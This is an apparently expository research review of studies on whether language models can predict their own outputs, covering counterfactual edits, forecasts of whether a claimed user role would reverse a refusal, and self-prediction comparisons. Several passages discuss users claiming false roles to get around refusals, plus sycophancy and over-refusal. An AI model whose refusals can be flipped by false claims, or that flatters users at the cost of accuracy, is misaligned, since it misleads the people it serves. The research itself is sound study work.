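$$d(z, z') = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k - z'_k|}{\max(z_k) - \min(z_k)}.$$

The excess distance is how much further the model's edit $z'$ lies from the original input $z$ than the nearest input $z^*$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\mathrm{ED} = d(z, z') - d(z, z^*).$$

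A minimal edit has an excess distance of zero. In one example from the paper, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 70B had to change a house's features so that its price fell below $1.5 million. The house had 8,000 square feet, one bedroom, four bathrooms and three floors. The model cut it to 2,000 square feet, two bathrooms and two floors, which is a distance of 0.41 from the original. If we assume, for illustration, that a cut to 7,000 square feet would have been enough, the nearest distance is 0.03 and the excess is 0.38.

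### Too far, or not far enough

Mayne and colleagues tested seven models: Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. In one prompt, they asked only for an edit that would change the answer. In the other, they asked for the smallest such edit, explained Gower's distance and told the model to land "just the other side of your internal decision boundary". The table shows averages over the seven models. "Exact" is the share of all edits that were both valid and minimal.

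| Task | Any edit: valid | Excess distance | Exact | Smallest edit: valid | Excess distance | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97.1% | 0.13 | 8.5% | 36.3% | 0.02 | 18.1% |
| House prices | 95.6% | 0.36 | 0.0% | 19.6% | 0.03 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | 97.9% | 0.36 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.02 | 14.4% |

With the first prompt, the models' edits nearly always changed their answers but were much larger than necessary. Every edit by o3 was valid, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To make a cheap house expensive, o3 chose the largest possible house in 46% of cases, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Any model would presumably classify that house as expensive, so o3 could choose it without predicting its own threshold.

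With the second prompt, most edits were too small to change the answer. Exact hits still rose from an average of 2.9% across the three tasks to 14.9%, and slightly more than half of the valid edits were now minimal. The rise could reflect self-knowledge, but it could also come from inputs that were already close to the boundary, where, as Mayne and colleagues point out, a cautious edit works. A rule that always moved one feature one step in the obvious direction would score exact hits in the same way. The paper doesn't report how often such a rule would succeed, so we can't tell whether the model did better than the rule would.

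The low excess distances for the second prompt need similar care. They cover only valid edits, which come disproportionately from inputs near the boundary, whereas the figures for the first prompt cover nearly all inputs. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure ignores how far invalid edits fell short.

Even so, the failure on house prices is striking because the task is simpler than it looks. By Gower's distance, removing one bedroom is a larger edit than cutting the area by 2,000 square feet, so the smallest edit will often change only the area. The model then only has to work out how much to change it.

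### Why the edits miss

To check whether the models have a stable threshold to find, Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B 50 rewordings of the income question at temperature 1.0. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the model's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 wordings. Counting the rest as valid would raise Llama's validity on this task only from 15% to about 22%.

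Poor arithmetic doesn't explain much of the failure either. In 1,000 trials, models had to pick which of four houses was closest to a given one by Gower's distance. The reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time, yet their smallest edits mostly failed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was right only 71% of the time but had the highest validity of any model on the income task (67%). In one printed reasoning trace, DeepSeek-R1 70B doesn't divide by the number of features, but this doesn't affect which single change is smallest.

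Self-prediction seems a more likely weak point. The researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It reasoned about houses instead, for example that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. That is a sensible way to work out what would change a house's price, but the prompt asked what would change the model's answer.

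The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan. The model had to propose an edit, predict how it would answer the edited input in a new conversation, adjust the edit, repeat this for at least five candidates and choose the smallest one that worked. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the excess distance grew from 0.025 to 0.033. The researchers noticed that the predictions were often wrong, but they didn't measure how often.

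This result leaves open whether models can find the boundary by predicting their own decisions. The paper reports that the model followed the plan well, but in the trace it prints, the model compares four possible changes and predicts the outcome of only one, a cut from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet, so it didn't carry out the search there. A better test would score each prediction separately, to show whether the model searches badly or predicts badly.

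Changing the temperature or the wording of the request for an edit made little difference. Three other distance measures gave the same pattern for Llama 3.3 70B. The paper says this check of distance measures used house prices, but its figures for Gower's distance are identical to Llama's results on income. The check therefore probably covers only the task on which models overshot least.

### Edits to ordinary text

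*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested seven open models on six datasets. On film reviews, six of the seven models changed their own verdict with at least 84% of their edits. On school mathematics, where the edited problem had to lead the model to a particular number, between 0% and 13% of edits succeeded.

In one of the mathematics problems, a box holds 2 pounds of sweets, then its weight triples, rises by 2 pounds and doubles. A Llama 70B model correctly answered 16. Asked to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26 in a fresh context. Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25. So part of the failure here is poor arithmetic, which has little to do with the model's ability to predict its own behavior.

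In the same experiments, Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, had 0% validity on the mathematics problems in fresh contexts. Its validity was 86% when the earlier conversation stayed in context, presumably because the model could copy the target number from it.

The set most similar to refusals, out of the six, has 70 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to grant a loan. Five of the seven models had 84% to 90% validity on it, and their valid edits changed 14% to 32% of the text on average. Nobody knows whether smaller edits would have worked. When Llama 3.3 70B first had to list the words behind its decision and then change only those, its valid edits shrank from 30% of the text to 11%, but its validity fell from 90% to 47%. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

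The two studies also tested some of the same models on a similar income question. Llama 3.3 70B had 100% validity in the study by Mayne and colleagues but 67% in the earlier study. DeepSeek-R1 32B had 89% and 34%, while Gemma 2 27B had almost 100% in both. The descriptions in the earlier study included details such as occupation, and the models usually changed little of the text. Near-perfect validity may therefore depend on having a few features that a model can set to extreme values.

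### Do more capable models do better?

Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success. By contrast, *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* calls size the strongest determinant of whether an edit works. It tested ten Llama and Qwen models on film reviews and on whether one sentence follows from another. Across all its settings, each doubling in size went with a rise of about 12 percentage points in validity. With its basic prompt, the Qwen models changed their own answers this often:

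| Parameters (billions) | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | 53% |
| 3 | 22% | 55% |
| 7 | 65% | 80% |
| 14 | 81% | 84% |
| 32 | 92% | 95% |
| 72 | 94% | 94% |

Differences in the sizes of the models tested explain most of the disagreement. The large gains come below 14 billion parameters, and the smallest model that Mayne and colleagues tested has 27 billion. Qwen shows almost no gain between 32 and 72 billion. The Llama results are less clear, because validity between 8 and 70 billion parameters rose only from 80% to 82% on reviews but from 65% to 87% on sentence pairs. Some of the smallest models' failures may also have nothing to do with explanation, since a model that calls every review negative will give the same verdict however good its edit is.

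The studies also measured different things. *An Empirical Study* asked for minimal edits but checked only how much of the original text they kept, and did not claim they were the smallest possible. In its example, a review that calls a film "dull, predictable" and unengaging becomes one that calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. The edit reverses every criticism, though one or two changes might have been enough. High validity on this task is closer to what Mayne and colleagues found when they asked for any edit, where their models also averaged above 95%.

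Editing film reviews also requires less self-knowledge, because readers broadly agree on which words make a review negative. A model can therefore change its own verdict by making an edit that would change most readers' verdicts. *An Empirical Study* found that larger models more often edited words that human annotators had marked as evidence. It treats this as a sign of better self-explanation, but better reading would have the same effect. Its basic prompt describes the goal as changing the prediction of "the classifier", without telling the model that it is the classifier. When the model's own judgement stayed in the conversation, validity was higher in 16 of 20 comparisons. The model may have used some self-knowledge, or the earlier exchange may just have made the task clearer.

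In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' results, larger models usually produced valid edits more often than smaller ones. Their text appears to disagree with both studies because it says that smaller models tend to do better. With the basic prompt, the larger Llama had higher validity than the smaller one on all six sets of texts, for example 90% against 33% on the yes-or-no decisions. Across the Llama, Gemma and Mistral pairs, the larger model had higher validity in 12 of 18 comparisons and lower validity in five.

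Larger models are better at writing an edit that works, at least up to a point, but there is no good evidence that they are better at finding the smallest one. The best result at finding the smallest edit was o3's on house prices, where 24% of its edits were exact and no other model exceeded 14%, but o3 had no such lead on the other two tasks. Nobody has published the same test on the much stronger models released since.

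### From house prices to refusals

Both kinds of failure could occur with refusals, but the size of an edit is harder to measure for requests than for houses. "I am locked out of my flat" adds more text than "my", but word count is a poor guide to how much a request has changed, and nobody can list every possible version. *DDOR* (2026) partly addresses this problem for harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. It uses delta debugging, a software-testing technique that repeatedly removes parts of an input and tests what is left, to find a minimal fragment that triggers the refusal. A second model then replaces only that fragment, which gives researchers a small, tested edit to compare with the one the refusing model wrote. But a search that works by removing text would miss cases where adding a sentence about being locked out would have been enough.

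Researchers can also test a model's stated reason without asking the model to write the edit. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small models to choose between short profiles and say what a rejected profile lacked. Rastogi then added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than an irrelevant sentence of similar length did (odds ratio 3.57, 95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not significant in a second group of models, or when the first three models chose between six profiles. With six profiles, even the irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned.

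Besides adding "I am locked out of my flat" to the lock request, the experimenter should try an irrelevant sentence, such as "I painted my flat last week", to see whether any extra sentence about the flat would have the same effect.

Evidence from refusals suggests that small edits can matter. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) changed one feature at a time in 116 requests and sent them to eight models. Turning a request to do something into a question about whether it is acceptable raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. Some of this rise may depend on how the study labelled replies, since "no, that would be misconduct" answers the question and is an odd thing to call a refusal. By contrast, changing the user's role rarely caused a refusal in the data of Guo and colleagues, who train models to forecast such changes, so a model that offered a new role as the change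 that would make it refuse would usually be wrong.

The model may also decline to write the edit. In the misconduct study, Claude Fable 5.1 had to change one feature of a request while preserving the misconduct, and it refused 40 of 200 rewrites. A model that has just refused a harmful request may be even less willing to write a version it would accept, because doing so would help the user evade the refusal. The requests it did edit would then be a biased sample, probably with too many mild ones. Unconstrained edits also often drift away from realistic inputs, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) warns in its work on explanations that help others predict a model.

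Larsen found that refusals can change from one try to the next, so the reassuring check on stable boundaries doesn't apply to them. Researchers would need to try both the original and edited requests repeatedly before counting an edit as valid.

There is also reason to expect better results on refusals, because developers train models directly on which requests to decline, and their training data includes a good deal about what chat assistants refuse. Models get no comparable training on the area at which they start to call a house expensive. Gondil's high accuracy figures fit this, but those forecasts were weakest near the boundary between complying and refusing, which is where a minimal edit lies.

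## Training a model to say whether a change would alter its refusal

Guo and colleagues at MIT trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to predict whether its response to a request would change if the line stating the user's role were removed. This appears to be the most direct test so far of whether a model can predict whether a change to a request would reverse its refusal.

Training changes some of the model's refusals. Where the trained model and the original differ, the forecasts tend to fit the trained model, even though all the training labels describe the original. This is the main finding, which Guo and colleagues call introspective coupling. They also find it for two other kinds of decision, but it is weakest for refusals, and most of the experiments meant to explain it used multiple-choice questions.

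### From a request to a label

The harmless requests come from FalseReject, a public collection of prompts that test whether a model refuses too much, and the harmful ones come from WildJailbreak, which is also public. GPT-5 wrote the lines about the user. Some, such as the children's homework club mentioned earlier, were meant to push the model towards refusing, and others, such as the certified sex-education teacher, were meant to push it towards helping. Guo and colleagues chose roles because people use them to get around refusals, for instance by claiming to write fiction, and because a role such as kindergarten teacher may make a model too cautious.

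The lock request can show how an item is made, although this particular item is invented. The experimenter puts "This user is an apprentice locksmith" in the system prompt, the text that sets up a conversation before the user's first message. The experimenter sends the request with that line and again without it, and a judge model marks each reply as refusing or complying. Suppose the model helps the apprentice but refuses when the line is missing. The training question then shows the request with the line and asks how the assistant's answer would change if the line were gone. The correct answer is that it would change to a refusal. There are four possible labels:

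| Response with the role | Response without it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| helps | refuses | would change to refusal |
| refuses | helps | would change to compliance |
| helps | helps | would not change from compliance |
| refuses | refuses | would not change from refusal |

The judge has only two labels, so it must give one of them to a reply that explains the pins but leaves out the steps. Larsen's results suggest that this choice alone could change a fair number of labels.

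The trained model never learned to give the label "would change to refusal", which applies to the rare reversals mentioned earlier. Guo and colleagues attribute their rarity to safety training, which keeps a model's refusals stable whatever the system prompt contains. Going by the template for labels, the reversals are probably cases like the apprentice locksmith's, in which the role obtained help that the model would otherwise refuse. But the researchers describe them as cases where the system-prompt intervention "flips a response to refusal", which could also mean that adding a role turned help into a refusal.

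On either reading, the trained model can predict that a change would turn a refusal into help, but not the reverse. If the template is right, a model that has helped the apprentice will always predict that it would have helped without the badge. Asking the model would therefore not reveal whether a false claim about a job had led it to help when it would otherwise have refused.

The task also covers only one of the four kinds of change described at the start, a change of role, and only tests removing the role. The model never has to predict what would happen if a user added a role, gave a purpose or reworded the request. Removing the role also leaves the system prompt empty, so a reversal could partly reflect the absence of any system prompt. Replacing the role with a neutral line, such as "This user likes painting", would separate the two effects. Karvonen and colleagues, who train models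 on edits to real conversations, describe tests with a planted cue as narrow because they involve one known feature of the input and one behaviour chosen in advance.

### Learning to forecast while keeping the old behaviour

A model trained only to give these labels may start to behave differently when it gets an ordinary request, because the same network does both jobs. Guo and colleagues therefore train for two goals at once. The training procedure minimises

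$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p(e \mid q)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(y \mid x)\,\|\,p(y \mid x)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $p_0$ is the original model and $p$ the model in training.

The first term scores the model's forecasts. Here $q$ is the question about removing the role and $e$ is the correct label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 80%, the penalty is 0.22. At 10% it is 2.30, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

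The second term penalises changes in behaviour. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the dilemma experiment, to measure how far the model's responses $y$ to ordinary requests $x$ have moved from the original model's. For simplicity, we can treat the reply to the lock request as a single choice between refusing and not refusing. If the original model refused 70% of the time and the model in training refuses 50% of the time, the penalty is 0.08 times $\lambda$. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 1. Setting it to 0 removes the penalty, so the model's responses can move further from the original's.

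The model's behaviour drifts somewhat even with the penalty. After training, Guo and colleagues send the model requests it didn't see in training, with and without the role, and build new labels from its responses. They then score each forecast twice, once against the original model's label and once against the trained model's.

Suppose the original model helped the apprentice locksmith but refused without the badge, while the trained model helps in both cases. A forecast of "would not change from compliance" is then right about the trained model but wrong about the original. Nothing in the training data indicated that the model's behaviour had changed.

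Two scores summarise the results. Explanation Exact Match is the share of forecasts that match a set of labels on both whether the response changes and what it would be without the cue. Behavioral Exact Match is the share of items on which the trained and original models respond alike both with and without the cue. If the two models agreed on 90% of items with the cue and 90% without it, and the disagreements were independent, this score would be 81%.

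### Where the old and new labels disagree

Guo and colleagues ran the same procedure on two other tasks. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam-style test, with a hint such as "Hint: A" added, and predicts what it would answer without the hint. In the other, the model judges whether the writer of a Reddit post behaved badly, given a system prompt that frames the story, and predicts what it would decide without that prompt. Both tasks are about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

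On all three tasks, forecasts matched the current model's labels better than the original model's. This gap can come only from items where the two sets of labels differ. On those items, the forecasts matched the current model's labels 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

When $\lambda$ was 0, the result reversed. The model drifted further from the original, and its forecasts matched the original's behavior better than its own. A developer who trained a model only on a fixed set of forecasts could therefore end up with one that predicts its old behavior better than its current behavior.

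The 63% figure is easy to mistake for an accuracy. In an invented example, the current and original labels differ on 20 of 100 items. If the model is right about 75 of the other 80, and about its current behaviour on 13 of the 20, it scores 88% against the current labels and at most 82% against the original ones. Coupling accounts for only the difference between these two scores. Guo and colleagues plot the overall refusal scores but discuss only how those scores compare with one another.

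It is also hard to tell whether 63% differs from an even split by more than chance without knowing the number of disagreements. The standard error would be about 5 points with 100 disagreements, which would make chance an unlikely explanation, but about 9 points with 30, which would make the result weak evidence.

Results may be weaker for refusals than for the other tasks because of random variation in the replies. An exam answer is a single letter, but a refusal label depends on a freely written reply and how the judge reads it. If the researchers sampled one reply per version, some labels would differ between the two sets even if training had changed nothing, and forecasts would match current behaviour in only about half of those cases. Suppose 57% of the disagreements arose this way, and the forecasts matched current behaviour in 80% of the rest. The overall figure would then be 63%,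 and coupling could be as strong for refusals as for exam hints but hidden by noise. Repeated sampling, as in Larsen's study, would show whether this is so.

The model's forecasts may match its current behaviour better simply because drift makes the most common label more common. For example, if the current label was "no change" in 13 of 20 disagreements, a model that always forecast "no change" would match current behaviour in 65% of them. The separate F1 scores rule out a model that always gives this answer, because for refusals both the "change" and "unchanged" scores were higher against the current labels than against the original ones. A model that only leaned towards the common label would be harder to rule out.

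### A weak baseline

Guo and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B without training it on forecasts, giving it a few solved examples in the prompt instead. It scored only 14% to 18% across the three tasks, and they conclude that the untrained model can't explain itself in this way.

However, the refusal task has only four labels, and one is almost absent from the data, so the most common label must cover at least about a third of the test set. Always giving that label would beat the untrained model by a wide margin. A score below this baseline suggests that the model misunderstood the task or the answer format.

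The researchers describe this kind of mistake in another experiment, where the untrained model was supposed to give the answer it would choose without a hint but gave the hinted answer instead. Scoring the two parts of the forecast separately on refusals would show whether the same thing happened there. Without those scores, the low baseline shows that training taught Qwen3-8B to do the task as posed, but not how much the model could already predict. The larger models in Gondil's experiment forecast single refusals well without training, though that is an easier question.

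### Changing the refusals during training

A model's forecasts may match its current behaviour because they follow changes in that behaviour, or because the behaviour moves towards what the model has learned to forecast. One way to tell is to change the behaviour with other training data and see whether the forecasts change to match. Binder and colleagues had earlier tried a version of this test on synthetic tasks.

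Guo and colleagues did it twice for refusals. In both cases they trained the model on its original forecast labels as before, while mixing in extra data that contained no forecasts:

- FineWeb, a collection of ordinary web pages, which shifted refusals in no particular direction;
- a set of harmful requests with blunt refusals, which differ from Qwen3-8B's usual long and indirect ones.

Both additions changed which requests the model refused, but its forecasts still matched its current behaviour better than they matched the original model's behaviour. They also matched its current behaviour better than forecasts from a second model that had the same forecast training but never saw the extra data. So the model's accuracy did not come only from requests on which nothing had changed.

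The result of the experiment with blunt refusals has a simpler possible explanation than self-knowledge. A forecast question contains the harmful request, and a model trained to write refusals after harmful requests may become more likely to write "refusal" after any text that contains one. Asking the model to forecast another model's responses would test this, because those forecasts shouldn't shift if the original shift reflects self-knowledge. The FineWeb experiment is less open to this objection because ordinary web pages contain few examples of refusals. It is therefore better evidence, even though the training had a less directed effect on behaviour.

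The clearest evidence that forecasts follow behaviour comes from a version of the hint task. Guo and colleagues invented nonsense science questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal", and taught the model arbitrary answers to them without giving it any forecast labels for these questions. When they added hints to the questions it had learned, the model correctly forecast what it would have answered without the hint about 90% of the time. A model that had never seen the questions could forecast those answers only at chance level. Because the answers were arbitrary, the correct forecasts must draw on what the model learned from the new training. Nobody has run a comparable test in which a model learns an arbitrary new refusal, such as declining questions about invented crystals, and then has to forecast the effect of removing a role.

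Training on forecasts alongside other data lowered some benchmark scores. After training on the refusal task and web text from FineWeb, the model scored almost 7 points lower on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and about 5 points lower on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It gained 4 points on Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and most other scores barely changed. These figures don't separate the effect of the forecast training from the effect of the web text.

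### Evidence from exam hints only

Several of the findings about how coupling works come from the hint task alone.

| Question | Refusals | Exam hints |
|---|---|---|
| Do forecasts favour current behaviour? | yes, in 63% of disagreements | yes, in 79% |
| Does this survive other training? | yes, with two kinds of extra data | yes, with three |
| Does it occur in other models? | no test | yes, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B |
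| How accurate must the labels be? | no test | about 70%, with random errors |
| Can labels come from another model? | no test | yes, from Llama |
| Do forecasts and answers share activations? | no test | correlation of 0.89 |

To find out how accurate the labels must be, Guo and colleagues rewrote them at every training step. A chosen share matched the model's current behaviour, and the rest were random wrong answers. When at least 70% of the labels were correct, the model's forecasts matched its current behaviour better than the original model's. At 60% or below, forecast accuracy collapsed on both comparisons. The trained model's agreement with the original stayed near 50% throughout, so closeness to the original couldn't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that labels need to stay close to current behaviour during training. The threshold could differ for refusals, and a judge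 that mislabels replies would leave less room for other labelling errors.

The experiment with Llama's labels complicates this conclusion. Guo and colleagues replaced Qwen's labels with ones describing Llama-3.1-8B, while keeping Qwen's behaviour close to the original. The two models' labels agreed on only 53% of items. Even when every label came from Llama, Qwen's forecasts matched its own current behaviour better than they matched that of either original model. Their accuracy was 69%, down from 88% with Qwen's own labels.

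At 53% agreement, Llama's labels should fall well short of the 70% threshold. But the kind of error may matter as much as the number of errors, because a network can learn from the pattern in Llama's answers but not from random wrong answers. The hope is that developers could collect one set of labels and use it for several similar models. This would need a separate test for refusals, because companies set different policies on what their models should decline.

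The results at different learning rates are evidence against the researchers' account. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the network. Higher rates moved the model further from the original, and so further from its labels. If coupling depends on labels staying close to current behaviour, coupling should have weakened at these rates. Instead, the gap between the two forecast scores grew, while there was no gap at the lowest rate tested. Guo and colleagues report this as an open problem and suggest that large steps may make the network use its existing mechanisms for answering when it forecasts.

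The gap may grow partly because a model that drifts further has more items on which the old and new labels differ. If forecasts match current behaviour on 79% of these items and the original on 21%, the gap is 5.8 points when labels differ on 10% of all items and 23.2 points when they differ on 40%. Reporting the share of differing items on which forecasts match current behaviour, at each learning rate, would show whether coupling itself became stronger.

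Drift alone does not explain the gap. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, behaviour drifted at every size tested, but the gap appeared only when the added set was fairly large. Guo and colleagues wrote in the abstract of an earlier version that coupling occurs "only when" labels stay similar enough to behaviour. The current abstract drops the word "only", which fits this evidence better.

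### Looking inside the network

Guo and colleagues also examined whether the model uses the same internal information to answer a question and to forecast its answer. They used activation patching, which copies intermediate values from one run of a network into another. They chose pairs of exam questions with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to the first question but not the second. They copied the values at one layer and one position in the text from the first question's run into the second's, and measured how far this moved the model's answer. They repeated the copying while the model made its forecast.

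Copies that shifted the answer a lot also tended to shift the forecast a lot, with a correlation of 0.89 across positions. The correlation was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty on drift and 0.20 in the original model. The comparison with the model trained without the penalty is more useful because that model had also learned to make forecasts. The original model could barely make forecasts, so there was little reason to expect them to shift along with its answers.

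The high correlation concerns the model's answer with the hint present. Forecasting a reversal also requires its answer without the hint, and the evidence for that part is much weaker. When the researchers compared forecasts with the answer without the hint, they found a positive correlation for copies in one direction and none in the other, and the effects were about half as large. They note that this comparison is noisier because the two prompts don't share the positions where values were copied. Even so, the result gives only limited support to the idea that the model simulates its response to the changed question. For refusals, nobody has checked whether the model computes what it would do without the locksmith's badge.

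### Is this a stronger form of privileged access?

Guo and colleagues describe their result as evidence for a "different but potentially stronger" version of privileged access, because a model can predict its own behaviour better than that of the model it learned from, without labels for the drift between the two. They do not claim that the model has full access to its internal workings or any awareness of them.

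Coupling differs from the usual test, which compares two forecasters on one target, as in *Looking Inward*. Coupling compares how well one forecaster's predictions fit two targets. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by a group that includes three of the same researchers, also uses the usual comparison to test whether models describe their internal workings better than explanation methods built from other models do. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* also includes privilege in its definition of introspection, along with a causal link between a model's descriptions and the behaviour or mechanisms they describe. Coupling alone shows that forecasts and behaviour move together, but it doesn't show that an outsider would forecast less accurately.

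In one experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B to predict the current behaviour of the model that had learned to forecast itself. The copy was right 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the model's own forecasts. The copy had the advantage of training on labels that described the current model, whereas the model had trained on labels that described the original model. It is therefore unlikely that the model's behaviour had simply drifted and become easier to predict. The result is good evidence that the model used information about itself that the copy could not get from the labels.

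But the copy started from the same network and had the same general ability, so a different or more capable outside model might have learned more from the same labels. The experiment also appears to cover only exam hints, because its results use eight labels. That fits four answer letters that either change or stay the same, whereas refusals have four labels.

For refusals, the only other forecaster was the model trained without the extra web pages or blunt refusals. It did worse at predicting the model trained with them, but it had never been shown that model's new behaviour, so this comparison can't establish privileged access.

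A fair test would train a second model, such as Llama, on Qwen's current responses to the requests with and without roles, then compare the second model's forecasts with Qwen's own. This would need little computing power, since each training run that Guo and colleagues describe took at most a day on one or two high-end graphics processors. It would be harder to collect enough requests on which a role makes a difference, including some that Qwen refuses once the role is removed.

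## Comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's

A model that correctly predicts it would refuse the lock request without the apprentice's badge may be using information about itself, or it may be making a guess that any broadly trained model could make. Training a second model on the same evidence and comparing the two models' predictions can help separate these explanations. Three research groups have done this, and they found that a model often predicts details of its own short answers much better than another model does. The question closest to refusals is whether a model can also better predict how a change to a conversation would alter its response. One group found a large advantage there, and two found none. No published study appears to have made the comparison for refusals.

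### How the comparison works

Binder and colleagues introduced the design in its current form. They mention one precedent from 2022, in which Kadavath and colleagues tested whether models predict their own factual knowledge better than other models do. The results were mixed but mostly positive.

One simple prompt from their experiments is "What's the next animal? sheep, lion, cow", and the models might have to predict the second letter of M1's answer. M1 and the outsider, M2, train on the same examples of M1's replies, predict its replies to new kinds of prompt, and then swap roles.

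Each model trained on about 30,000 examples from six kinds of task, such as completing a sentence from Wikipedia. The test used six other kinds, including the animal sequences. The properties to predict stayed the same, so a model had to apply a skill such as "predict the second letter" to new prompts but didn't have to learn a new one. M2 also had a small advantage, because its examples described M1's behavior after M1 had been trained.

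The exchange of roles removes the effect of general ability. Suppose, as a simplification, that a score $s_{ft}$ for forecaster $f$ and target $t$ is the sum of the forecaster's ability, the ease of predicting the target, and a bonus $b$ that a model gets only for forecasting itself. Then

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl[(s_{11} + s_{22}) - (s_{12} + s_{21})\bigr].$$

Each model's ability and the ease of predicting each target appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If we compared the models in only one direction, the gap between $s_{11}$ and $s_{21}$ would include both the bonus and the difference in the models' ability.

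| Forecaster | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

The bonus from these four scores is about 15 points. The same calculation puts GPT-4o about 2 points below Llama as a forecaster, although GPT-4o was the stronger model in general. The bonus includes any advantage a model has in predicting itself, whether or not that advantage counts as introspection.

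### Predicting letters, words and numbers

Giving GPT-4o more examples of Llama's behaviour did not make it as accurate as Llama at predicting that behaviour. Binder and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,000 to 30,000. GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples, somewhat above the 31.8% in the main comparison but still 13 points below Llama's. Its accuracy in predicting GPT-4 also levelled off, at 36.2%, while GPT-4 predicted itself with 49.6% accuracy.

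The older GPT-3.5 beat the outsider by only 0.8 points, and it had no advantage on the kinds of task used in training. Binder and colleagues suspect that it was too weak to work out both its likely answer and a property of that answer in a single step.

Before training, even GPT-4o predicted itself with only 32.6% accuracy, close to the score for always giving the most common answer. Some of its later improvement may have come from learning to give usable answers. Untrained models declined about half of the forecasting questions or ignored the required format, and the researchers counted these replies as wrong. This doesn't affect the comparison between M1 and M2, because trained models nearly always gave a usable answer.

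The calibration results are harder to explain without some form of self-knowledge. During training, the models saw only the most likely outcome for each prompt, so the examples contained no direct information about how likely the alternatives were. The researchers measured the average gap between the probabilities of the forecasts and the probabilities of the replies. For forecasts of the second letter of the animal in Llama's reply, this gap was 23.0 points before training and 8.7 after Llama was trained on its own replies. It was 21.3 for GPT-4o trained on Llama's replies.

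However, Llama's calibration advantage was clear only for predictions of an answer's first word or second letter. It was unclear for predictions of whether an answer took a given ethical stance or was among a given set of options. A refusal is more like an ethical stance than a second letter, so this weakens the case for expecting the same advantage for refusals. GPT-4o's calibration advantage did extend to several kinds of property.

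In another test, the researchers further trained the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour, using 1,000 ordinary answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that included no predictions. This changed some of GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. On those prompts, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. At least 42.9% matched neither. The evidence for privileged access is also indirect, because no second model tried to predict the changed GPT-4o.

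Models failed to predict properties of their longer replies. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting whether their film review would be positive, what they would call a story's main character or how many words they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model can internally work out a word or two of its reply but not a whole review. Some refusals may be easier to predict, because a reply that opens with "I'm sorry, but I can't" is recognizable as a refusal from its first words. A reply that explains the pins at length and then leaves out the steps would be harder to predict.

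None of these scores covers refusals. The researchers excluded every prompt that the target model declined, in both training and scoring. In the acknowledgements, they thank a colleague for datasets on refusing dangerous requests, but none of the twelve kinds of task they list is about refusals.

### Would "Are you sure?" change the answer?

The most relevant experiment in *Looking Inward* has a model answer a multiple-choice question and then predict whether it would change its answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This prediction task has the same form as asking a model whether a locksmith's badge would change its refusal.

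Llama 70B, trained on its own behaviour, was right 74.5% of the time, well above the 50% baseline, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time. Binder and colleagues also tested whether models could tell that they had been influenced by a hint, such as a user's remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer B. They report that models had no advantage in predicting themselves there either, but give no scores.

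A gap of two points may be chance, but it is far from the 15-point advantage in the main experiment. A likely reason is that GPT-4o has more useful information here. Llama presumably abandons an answer more readily when the question is hard, and GPT-4o can judge how hard a question is. But it can't tell from a list of animals whether Llama would continue with "horse" or "goat".

If that is right, a model could predict reversals accurately using only common sense about the situation, such as the guess that proof of ownership makes help with a lock more likely.

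### A large advantage with exam hints

Li and colleagues found the opposite in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used the same kind of exam hints as Guo and colleagues, and the task was to predict whether the target's answer would change without the hint and which letter it would then choose. Li's team chose the hinted letter at random and balanced the data so that about half of the answers changed.

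Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B both trained on data about Qwen:

| Forecaster | Both parts right | Whether it changes (F1) | Which letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 87.0 | 90.6% |
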